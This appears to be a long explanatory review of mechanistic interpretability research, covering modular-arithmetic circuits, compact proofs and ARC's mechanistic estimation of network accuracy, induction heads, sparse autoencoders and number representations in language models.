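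The evidence for a shared first stage is good. The claim that the algorithms are identical is harder to accept, because the same researchers repeated Zhong's two measurements and still found differences. The designs overlapped a good deal on distance irrelevance. On gradient symmetricity, a statistical comparison showed what the researchers label a "very strong difference" in their table, although they write in the text that the two designs are very close on all metrics. They also found that some neurons in the standard transformer receive an extra term that attention has already multiplied, so Nanda and colleagues were at least partly right about the attention heads.

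Their fourth design gave the MLP layer a and b side by side, without adding them first, and its neurons kept both positions instead of only the midpoint. The points then formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc. They suggest that universality may mean sharing one shape or a flattened version of it, which is a weaker hypothesis than the original.

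Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add with a modulus of 31, using many different learning rules (the procedures that adjust the weights). Every rule that led to grokking produced the same calculation with waves, and none produced the Pizza. The torus helps to explain this apparent conflict with the earlier findings. These networks also received a and b side by side, so Moisescu-Pareja's account predicts a torus rather than a disc. The result is therefore only weak evidence about which algorithm transformers use.

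Sager and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many neurons carry out the calculation. With a standard learning rule, the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer did the work, and about 84 were nearly unused. When they changed the rule so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the work spread across the equivalent of 254 neurons. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but the algorithm was the same. The networks that spread the work widely were less affected when neurons were deleted at random, but the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

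In an ablation study, deleting the same number of neurons does more damage to one of these networks than to the other, which could easily mislead someone who didn't know the algorithm into thinking that the two work differently. The lobster models posed the opposite problem, since they behaved alike despite having different internal settings.

### What carries over from one network to the next

The waves have held up better than the rest of Nanda's explanation. They appear in transformers and plain networks, and under many learning rules. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them even in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But their frequencies depend on the random start, the number of neurons depends on the learning rule, and how the network combines a and b depends at least partly on its design.

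A researcher who studies a new network trained on modular addition therefore has a very good first guess about how it works. They still have to find its frequencies and work out which neurons use them. They also have reason to check the guess before relying on it, because some networks in Zhong's experiments were unexplained.

Earlier researchers who looked for waves in transformers trained on a slightly different task, modular multiplication, found all the frequencies in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock to this task by changing the order in which the numbers go round the circle. With a modulus of 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so each number from 1 to 4 has an exponent from 0 to 3. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For 3 × 4, the exponents are 3 and 2, which add up to 5 and wrap round to 1. The answer is therefore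 2¹, or 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. A method that looks for waves only in the ordinary order of the numbers could miss an algorithm that researchers already understand. Researchers still dispute whether the same ideas extend to operations other than arithmetic, such as rearranging a list.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of one algorithm side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worry that if small networks learn unrelated circuits for the same task, a large language model might contain many of them at once. Their own results make unrelated circuits less likely for modular addition, but they acknowledge that they have studied only that task.

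## How can one tell that an explanation of a small network is complete?

Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for their account of how a network does modular addition, but researchers kept arguing about what such networks compute. A similar dispute about a wider class of tasks led some of these researchers to try a stricter test. An explanation passes if someone can use it to work out the network's performance with less effort than running the network on all its inputs.

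### Two explanations of similar networks

In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two means doing one after the other. A network that learns a group operation receives two elements, a and b, and has to output their combination, ab.

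In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks use representations. A representation gives each element a matrix (a square table of numbers), chosen so that multiplying the matrices for a and b produces the matrix for ab. To score a candidate answer c, the network would multiply the matrix for ab by the inverse of the matrix for c and add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. The total is highest when c is the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the score in the Clock algorithm.

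Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and gave a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A smaller group inside a larger one divides it into equal parts called cosets. For example, the 120 rearrangements fall into five cosets of 24, according to where they move the fifth object. Suppose b moves that object to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4. Doing b and then a moves the fifth object to place 4, which leaves 24 possible answers. Similar facts about the other objects narrow these down to one, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

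Both teams could find evidence for their descriptions in the weights, partly because the two descriptions overlap. Any quantity that depends only on where the fifth object goes is a constant plus a part that belongs to a single four-dimensional representation. So the weights of a network that sorts elements into cosets will closely match a representation, even if the network multiplies no matrices.

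### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues suggested a way to compare explanations. They used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, then judged the explanation by the proof. A better explanation should prove a minimum closer to the network's actual accuracy, with less computation.

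Running a network on every possible input establishes its exact accuracy, while guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no computation. An explanation is valuable if it can be used to prove a high minimum accuracy with much less computation than checking every input.

The researchers studied a small transformer that picks the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, measuring its accuracy by brute force means running all 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. But if the network works by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it, a proof can check separately that attention favours larger numbers and that copying works. These checks involve only pairs or triples of numbers, and there are 262,144 triples. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding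 of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees of its accuracy.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues soon applied the method to the dispute about groups, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*. They found that the weights come from small sets of vectors, and that a representation's matrices rearrange the vectors within each set. In the four-dimensional representation, a set can have five vectors, one for each object, and following a vector amounts to following cosets. For networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, a proof based on this account ran about three times faster than brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

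This is good evidence that both earlier explanations left out something important, though a cleverer proof might have derived stronger guarantees from them. The weak guarantees for some networks are harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong for those networks or the proof may be too conservative.

Proofs tend to be too cautious because they have to allow for the worst case. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that fit no known pattern. Their effects may largely cancel in practice, but a proof cannot rely on this without checking it, and the possible errors add up through the calculation. Gross and colleagues identified these irregularities as a main obstacle to compact proofs.

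### Estimating instead of proving

Someone making an estimate can be less cautious, because they can treat irregularities with no known pattern as if they were random. Gabriel Wu took this approach in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), which studies a network that picks the largest number in a list. Wu aimed to estimate the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, without guaranteeing that the estimate was correct.

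The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has built its research around mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of a network's performance deduced from its weights, without running it on sampled inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how this reasoning differs from sampling. Suppose a network's input is a string of n bits, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, assuming the 100 inputs are typical. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs as 1 but keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 100/2ⁿ.

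That seemingly perverse answer makes the estimate a test of the explanation. If the network does output 1 every time, the estimator can get the right answer only when someone supplies the reason.

Someone could also cheat by writing an explanation that just states the network's accuracy. ARC prevents this by requiring the same explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC also limits the explanation to roughly the length of the network's description.

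One of the two ways ARC evaluates mechanistic estimates is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs typically gives a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of the truth. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given a suitable explanation, can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

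The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how unexpected the network's accuracy is. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. An explanation reduces the surprise by giving reasons for the accuracy. But it may rely on facts about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, and each of those facts adds surprise. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains in the accuracy given that explanation.

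Some surprise is unavoidable because training selected the network's weights from a vast number of alternatives. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied.

### Three networks from AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has worked longest on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at each step.

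ARC's wedge-by-wedge analysis of the ten-weight network predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The surprise in that analysis adds up as follows:

| Step in the explanation | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons to get an equivalent network | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six wedges and the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ | 0 |
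| Check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2,048 in the other two | 22 |
| Compare the predicted accuracy with the real one | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ accounts for more than half of the 40 bits of surprise. A match to 1 part in 2,048 contributes 11 bits, and it occurs in two wedges, which makes 22 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. But ARC did not measure that amount, so its conclusion that it fully understands the network is partly a judgement. The only firm limit on the amount of selection is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes up 32 bits.

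The analysis also led to a handmade network that is always right. It has two neurons, A and B, and every weight is 1 or −1. At each step, A becomes ReLU(B − A + x) and B becomes ReLU(A − B − x), where x is the new number. If the inputs are 3 and then 1, A is 3 and B is 0 after the first step, and A is 0 and B is 2 after the second. B is active at the end, which means the second number is smaller. If the inputs are 1 and then 3, A is active at the end.

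The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC did not think that checking its regions one by one would be an adequate explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, which use different amounts of computation and are roughly as efficient as sampling. An estimate for a single network can be right by luck, so they added noise to the weights many times and measured the average error over the altered networks. They again built an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the smaller one.

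### Where the explanation of 432 weights stops

With 16 neurons and ten input numbers, checking regions was no longer possible. The researchers looked for neurons with simple roles instead. They found that neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far, and take almost no input from the rest of the network. The important weights are all close to 1, −1 or 0. With those values, the neurons change as follows when the network reads a number x:

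new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 then holds the previous record, or zero if every earlier number was negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the new number beats that record. Their sum is always the current record.

Neurons 6 and 7 use these values to judge the latest number:

new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

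Neuron 7 shows how far the latest number falls short of the record. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest one. For a list that begins 3, 1, 5, 4, the four neurons take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the last step, neuron 7 is above zero, so 4 is not the largest number. Neuron 6 is zero, so no number except the 5 is larger than 4. Therefore, 4 is the second-largest number so far. Neuron 1 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number two places before the latest. ARC's handmade version of this network extends the idea to all ten positions.

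These five neurons suggest a sensible method, but they don't yield an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that fit no simple description. The researchers also rounded weights close to 1 or 0 to exactly those values, and they have not calculated how much error this causes. The error matters more for the more complicated neurons. Someone who relied on the handmade network might predict 99% accuracy, but the trained network's accuracy is 95.3%. A complete explanation would have to account for the trained network's wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

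ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to do the same for most of the larger *AlgZoo* networks. Several readers took up the problem, and one found that a simple formula closely predicts the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared.

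Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". Keane also found that the network is always right if every number except the largest two is set to zero, and worked out which neurons are active at each step for these inputs. Once the active neurons are known, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier to analyse.

But the network makes no mistakes on those simplified inputs, so its errors must come from the other eight numbers. An explanation that leaves them out cannot predict the error rate. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full solution.

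### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's main results since then are about networks with random weights, before any training. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would extend the method to networks as they train. Hilton expects that step to be much harder.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made only of MLP layers. The goal is to estimate a network's average output over random Gaussian inputs, given one particular set of random weights. The usual method is to run many inputs and average the outputs. The paper's method follows the whole distribution of activations through the layers without running any inputs.

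It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' average values, and the second-order ones describe how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The effect of multiplying by a layer's weights is easy to calculate. The effect of the ReLU is harder, so the researchers approximate it with a finite number of terms from a series.

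If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian. This is why a few low-order cumulants can describe the activations well.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions rather than ReLUs, but they tested the method on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. They ran about 17 billion samples to find the true averages.

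With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was about 1,000 times better than sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times better. With eight, it did worse than sampling when the researchers tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Approximation errors grow with depth, and the researchers don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks.

The method was especially good at estimating the chance of rare outputs. Sampling is of little use for an event too rare to appear in the sample. The method estimated probabilities as low as 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples.

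Training is likely to break the assumptions this method relies on. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Even in these networks, the high-order cumulants can be the largest, so dropping them may give a poor estimate. ARC wants to divide a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part that methods like this one could handle. Finding the structured part is the same problem that stopped the researchers at 432 weights.

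### A public contest

In June 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders with a contest, which Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants wrote programs to predict the average activity of a random network's neurons from its weights. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, limited the programs' computation and allowed any method, including sampling.

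The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons so that methods based on cumulants could compete. The computing limit was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

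The organisers do not appear to have published official results for either phase by early December, but participants have described their methods in detail. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), the leading published entries from the first phase mostly ran the network on inputs spread more evenly than random ones. One team's mechanistic method had 77% less error than a standard method using third-order cumulants, but still had about eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs. Another participant replaced parts of an estimator with their true values to see how much it could improve. Even with the exact value of every average and covariance, it would have placed only about fifth.

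The change of shape seems to have worked. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a cumulant method that ranked about tenth in September, and reported that analytic methods were outperforming pure sampling by a factor of about 200. ARC's published algorithm would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation, so much of the work went into compressing it.

An estimator can be very accurate and still depend on a pattern that nobody has explained. One of 504aldo's improvements halved the error without requiring more computation. It replaced most of a compute-heavy fourth-order calculation with the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer. 504aldo chose those numbers by fitting them to eight example networks, and does not know why the shortcut works.

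The Alignment Research Center (ARC) anticipated this problem and offered prizes for the best ideas as well as the best scores. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which set the rules for the idea prizes, say that ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. A judge has to identify these entries because the score doesn't show which they are.

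### Can a formula define "mechanistic"?

ARC's test has a gap because ARC has no formal definition of a mechanistic method. Its researchers hoped to get round this by finding a purely mathematical property that mechanistic methods have and sampling lacks. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that the most ambitious version of this idea had failed.

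The researchers chose the property of having a slight but lasting advantage over sampling. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of the errors over all sample sizes grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic method could always keep this sum finite. If so, they could have asked AI systems to search for methods with a finite sum, hoping that the results would be mechanistic.

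The researchers found methods with a finite total for several problems. But after about six months' work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample showing that such an advantage is not always possible, and the researchers verified it with the proof checker Lean. A finite total was also an imperfect guide, because choosing sample points evenly instead of randomly can produce one without any analysis of the network's mechanisms.

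The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a mechanistic method to do as well as sampling. But it means ARC still relies on its researchers' judgement to recognise a mechanistic method. Anyone can read the argument for a network of ten weights and check that it is deductive, but this will be harder with a long program written by an AI system.

### Is the standard too strict?

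An explanation can be useful long before it meets either of ARC's standards. Knowing the worm's touch circuit let researchers predict what would happen when they killed particular cells, though they couldn't have used it to calculate how often a worm responds to touch. Understanding five neurons from the 432-weight network was enough to inspire a better network. Someone who wants to repair one fault in a model, or find out why it gave a particular answer, may never need to estimate its overall accuracy.

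ARC partly accepts this. It now puts more effort into matching sampling than into full understanding as measured by surprise accounting, which it considers harder. It also thinks partial success could have practical benefits.

Its main reason for a demanding standard is to predict rare disasters. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 1 in 10¹⁸, so testers would almost certainly never see it happen. Someone who understood the model's structure could estimate each probability separately and multiply them. An explanation that covers nearly all of a model's behaviour could easily miss such a case, because the behaviour it leaves out may include the catastrophe.

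*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how this might work in a powerful AI system. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve a mechanistic estimate of the model's chance of catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to reduce that estimate, even if they had never seen a failure.

This is a good argument for high standards when the aim is to rule out rare failures, but it is much weaker for other uses of interpretability. The argument also depends on having a mathematical description of the model's inputs. Wu and colleagues had one because they chose a Gaussian distribution, but nobody has a formula for the text that people send to a language model. They list this among the open problems.

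ARC also does not expect people to read its explanations. It thinks that most networks will have structure too complicated for anyone to understand in full, and that an explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. Such an explanation could match sampling and still fail Lillicrap and Kording's most important test, which is whether a description is short enough for a person to grasp.

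## Which mechanisms found in small networks also appear in large ones?

Researchers have looked hardest in large models for three mechanisms first worked out in small networks: attention heads that copy repeated text, features stored in superposition, and addition using waves. Large language models have some form of all three, but these versions are messier than those in small networks, and the evidence for them is weaker.

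### Induction heads

A language model usually predicts the end of a document better than the beginning, because it has more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. The term also covers few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic worked out one mechanism for in-context learning in very small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The mechanism relies on attention heads called induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. For example, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* contains "The Dursleys" several times, and a model might split this into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears again, the head raises the score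 of "leys".

This takes two heads in different layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position that holds "leys" also records that "urs" came before it. The induction head in the second layer compares the current token, "urs", with these records. It finds a match at the earlier "leys", draws information from that position and raises the score of "leys" as the next token. One layer isn't enough because no position holds a record of the previous token until a head has copied that information there.

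The researchers derived this from the weights. Because the network had no MLP layers, they could write its output as a sum with one term for each route from input to output. Removing the routes that pass through two heads in a row barely changed the predictions, and the individual heads in the second layer mattered most. The researchers then checked two tables of numbers for each induction head. The table that determines where the head attends favoured positions just after a copy of the current token. The table that determines how the attended token changes the prediction raised that token's own score. The researchers also tested the network on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is no help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

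Even this account of a two-layer network needed a correction. A software bug had hidden some of the links between heads, and two of the induction heads turned out to also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They could not analyse the weights of models with MLP layers as they had for the two-layer network, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. When given a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's score. A head that passes this test may still work differently from the one in the two-layer network. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they had seen signs of another method, in which an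 earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the next position.

Researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models. But when the researchers let a single layer use information about the previous token, one-layer models improved at in-context learning too. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning.

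Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

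They also found induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy. One attends to the matching word in the other language when the model translates a sentence. Another was found on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type as the current one. Examples like these made it plausible that induction heads do much of the in-context learning in large models. The most compelling alternative, according to Olsson and colleagues, is that larger models, which have more heads, use other mechanisms that a small model has no room for.

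### How much in-context learning do they explain?

Researchers soon found such a mechanism in function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this representation to a model's activations can make the model do the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The strongest heads of each kind were mostly different heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore hurt accuracy because it also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing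 induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly.

In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Someone who studied only that model would have greatly overestimated how much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality.

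Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss fell over a long text, not few-shot accuracy, so their earlier result isn't simply wrong. By their measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in models with about 3 billion parameters. It also showed that a model's reliance on induction heads depends on more than its size. One model began training with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. This model relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model of the same depth, and so did a model that ran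 one block of layers twice.

Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and never saw the reverse. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by discouraging copying while training a model with a billion parameters. They ignored the model's errors on the 31.7% of training tokens that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier identical pair of tokens. The model became much worse at repeating random tokens and developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

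The altered model still learned tasks that require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for a model trained normally. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded examples with the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need a burst of induction heads to learn such tasks. It doesn't show that a model could learn them without any induction heads, because the altered model still had some.

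Larger models also have a version of the induction mechanism that works on whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found heads that attend to the last token of a word and copy its meaning. Removing these heads damaged translation but not word-for-word copying. Removing the ordinary induction heads stopped the models from copying nonsense and made them paraphrase sentences they were asked to copy. The result was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, which had much less training than the other three.

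Induction heads are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong ones in all eight small open models it tested. In one of these, however, removing the MLP layer beside the top induction head hurt copying more than removing the head did, and the account of copying based on two-layer models includes no MLP layers. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned patterns in artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but one with 3 billion still did somewhat better.

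A simple equation can also predict when induction heads will form during training, based on the batch size (how much text the model processes between weight updates) and the length of each text (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). The size of the model makes no difference to the timing. The number of heads depends on what else the model can use for copying. On one test, the models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which have a built-in copying component, developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

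Induction heads are therefore one of the best-supported examples of a mechanism that appears in both small and large networks. The two-layer network was a much poorer guide to how much they contribute in larger models, because it was too small to contain other mechanisms that contribute a lot in those models.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the list. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives its formula:

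x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and b is a list of adjustable constants. The table of weights W assigns each feature a direction in the smaller space, and its transpose Wᵀ reads the features back out. With five rarely active features and two dimensions, the directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

The angles between the directions show why sharing works. Suppose each direction has length 1 and only one feature is active, at full strength. Reading out that feature gives 1. Its two neighbours on the pentagon give 0.31 even though they are inactive, and the two features on the far side give −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero. A small negative constant in b removes the false 0.31s, and slightly longer directions bring the active feature back up to 1. Two neighbouring features that are active together then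 each come out about 45% too high. This seldom happens if features are rarely active, so storing all five is worth an occasional error.

If language models store features this way, reading single neurons won't reveal them, but another method might. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It describes each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary with many more directions than the model has neurons. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual quantity that training minimises:

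error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for using many directions)

This time x is the list of activations, and x̂ is the autoencoder's copy of it. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, as Barez and colleagues recount. Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to a high value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model does, which a match between the feature and a topic would not show by itself.

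The autoencoders also have faults, and several come from the penalty. One feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates a related fault, called absorption, with the name "Lily", which should activate a feature for women's names and perhaps another for "Lily" itself. The penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two, so the autoencoder may learn a feature for women's names other than Lily. Anyone who relied on that feature to find women's names would miss every Lily. The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to use one feature for two properties that often occur together.

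The Matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption and merging by making some groups of features describe the activations without the rest. This makes those groups more likely to represent general properties. But Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and gave research on them a lower priority.

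These faults make superposition hard to confirm, though a model might store features this way even if autoencoders are a poor tool for finding them. Researchers choose the toy network's features, so they can check whether a method recovers them, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. An autoencoder will also describe almost any data with few active features, because its training rewards such descriptions. The best evidence that superposition carries over is that language models, like the image network in *Zoom In*, have many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and that directions spread over many neurons often work better than single neurons. However, there are competing explanations for such neurons, and the toy network's treatment of features as separate directions may be too simple, since the seven days of the week lie along a closed curve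 in one language model.

### Arithmetic

Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, came across this curve while testing whether algorithms from a toy network reappear in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with about 8 billion parameters. The toy network was a transformer with 4.8 million parameters that had learned to do division modulo 97 using waves much like those in Nanda's addition network. Llama was always right with a modulus of 3, but its accuracy fell to 56% with a modulus of 5 and 3% with a modulus of 97. Few people write about division modulo 97, so learning an algorithm for it would have done little to improve Llama's predictions during training.

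Ordinary addition is common in text, and the waves do appear in how language models handle it. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, represent whole numbers on a helix. The helix combines circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line that tracks the size of the number. The researchers argued that the models add by a version of the Clock algorithm.

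Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, found a similar set in Llama-3.1-8B in 2026, and Yudin reproduced the result. At layer 18 of 32, simple linear formulas can read a number's position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 36 + 59 = 95, the positions are:

| Period | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of 95 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 95 |

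Llama places numbers on several circles, and numbers that are close together on one circle are separated on others, as in the modular addition network. The frequencies in that network depended on its random initialization, whereas Llama's periods all divide 100, which suits numbers written in base ten.

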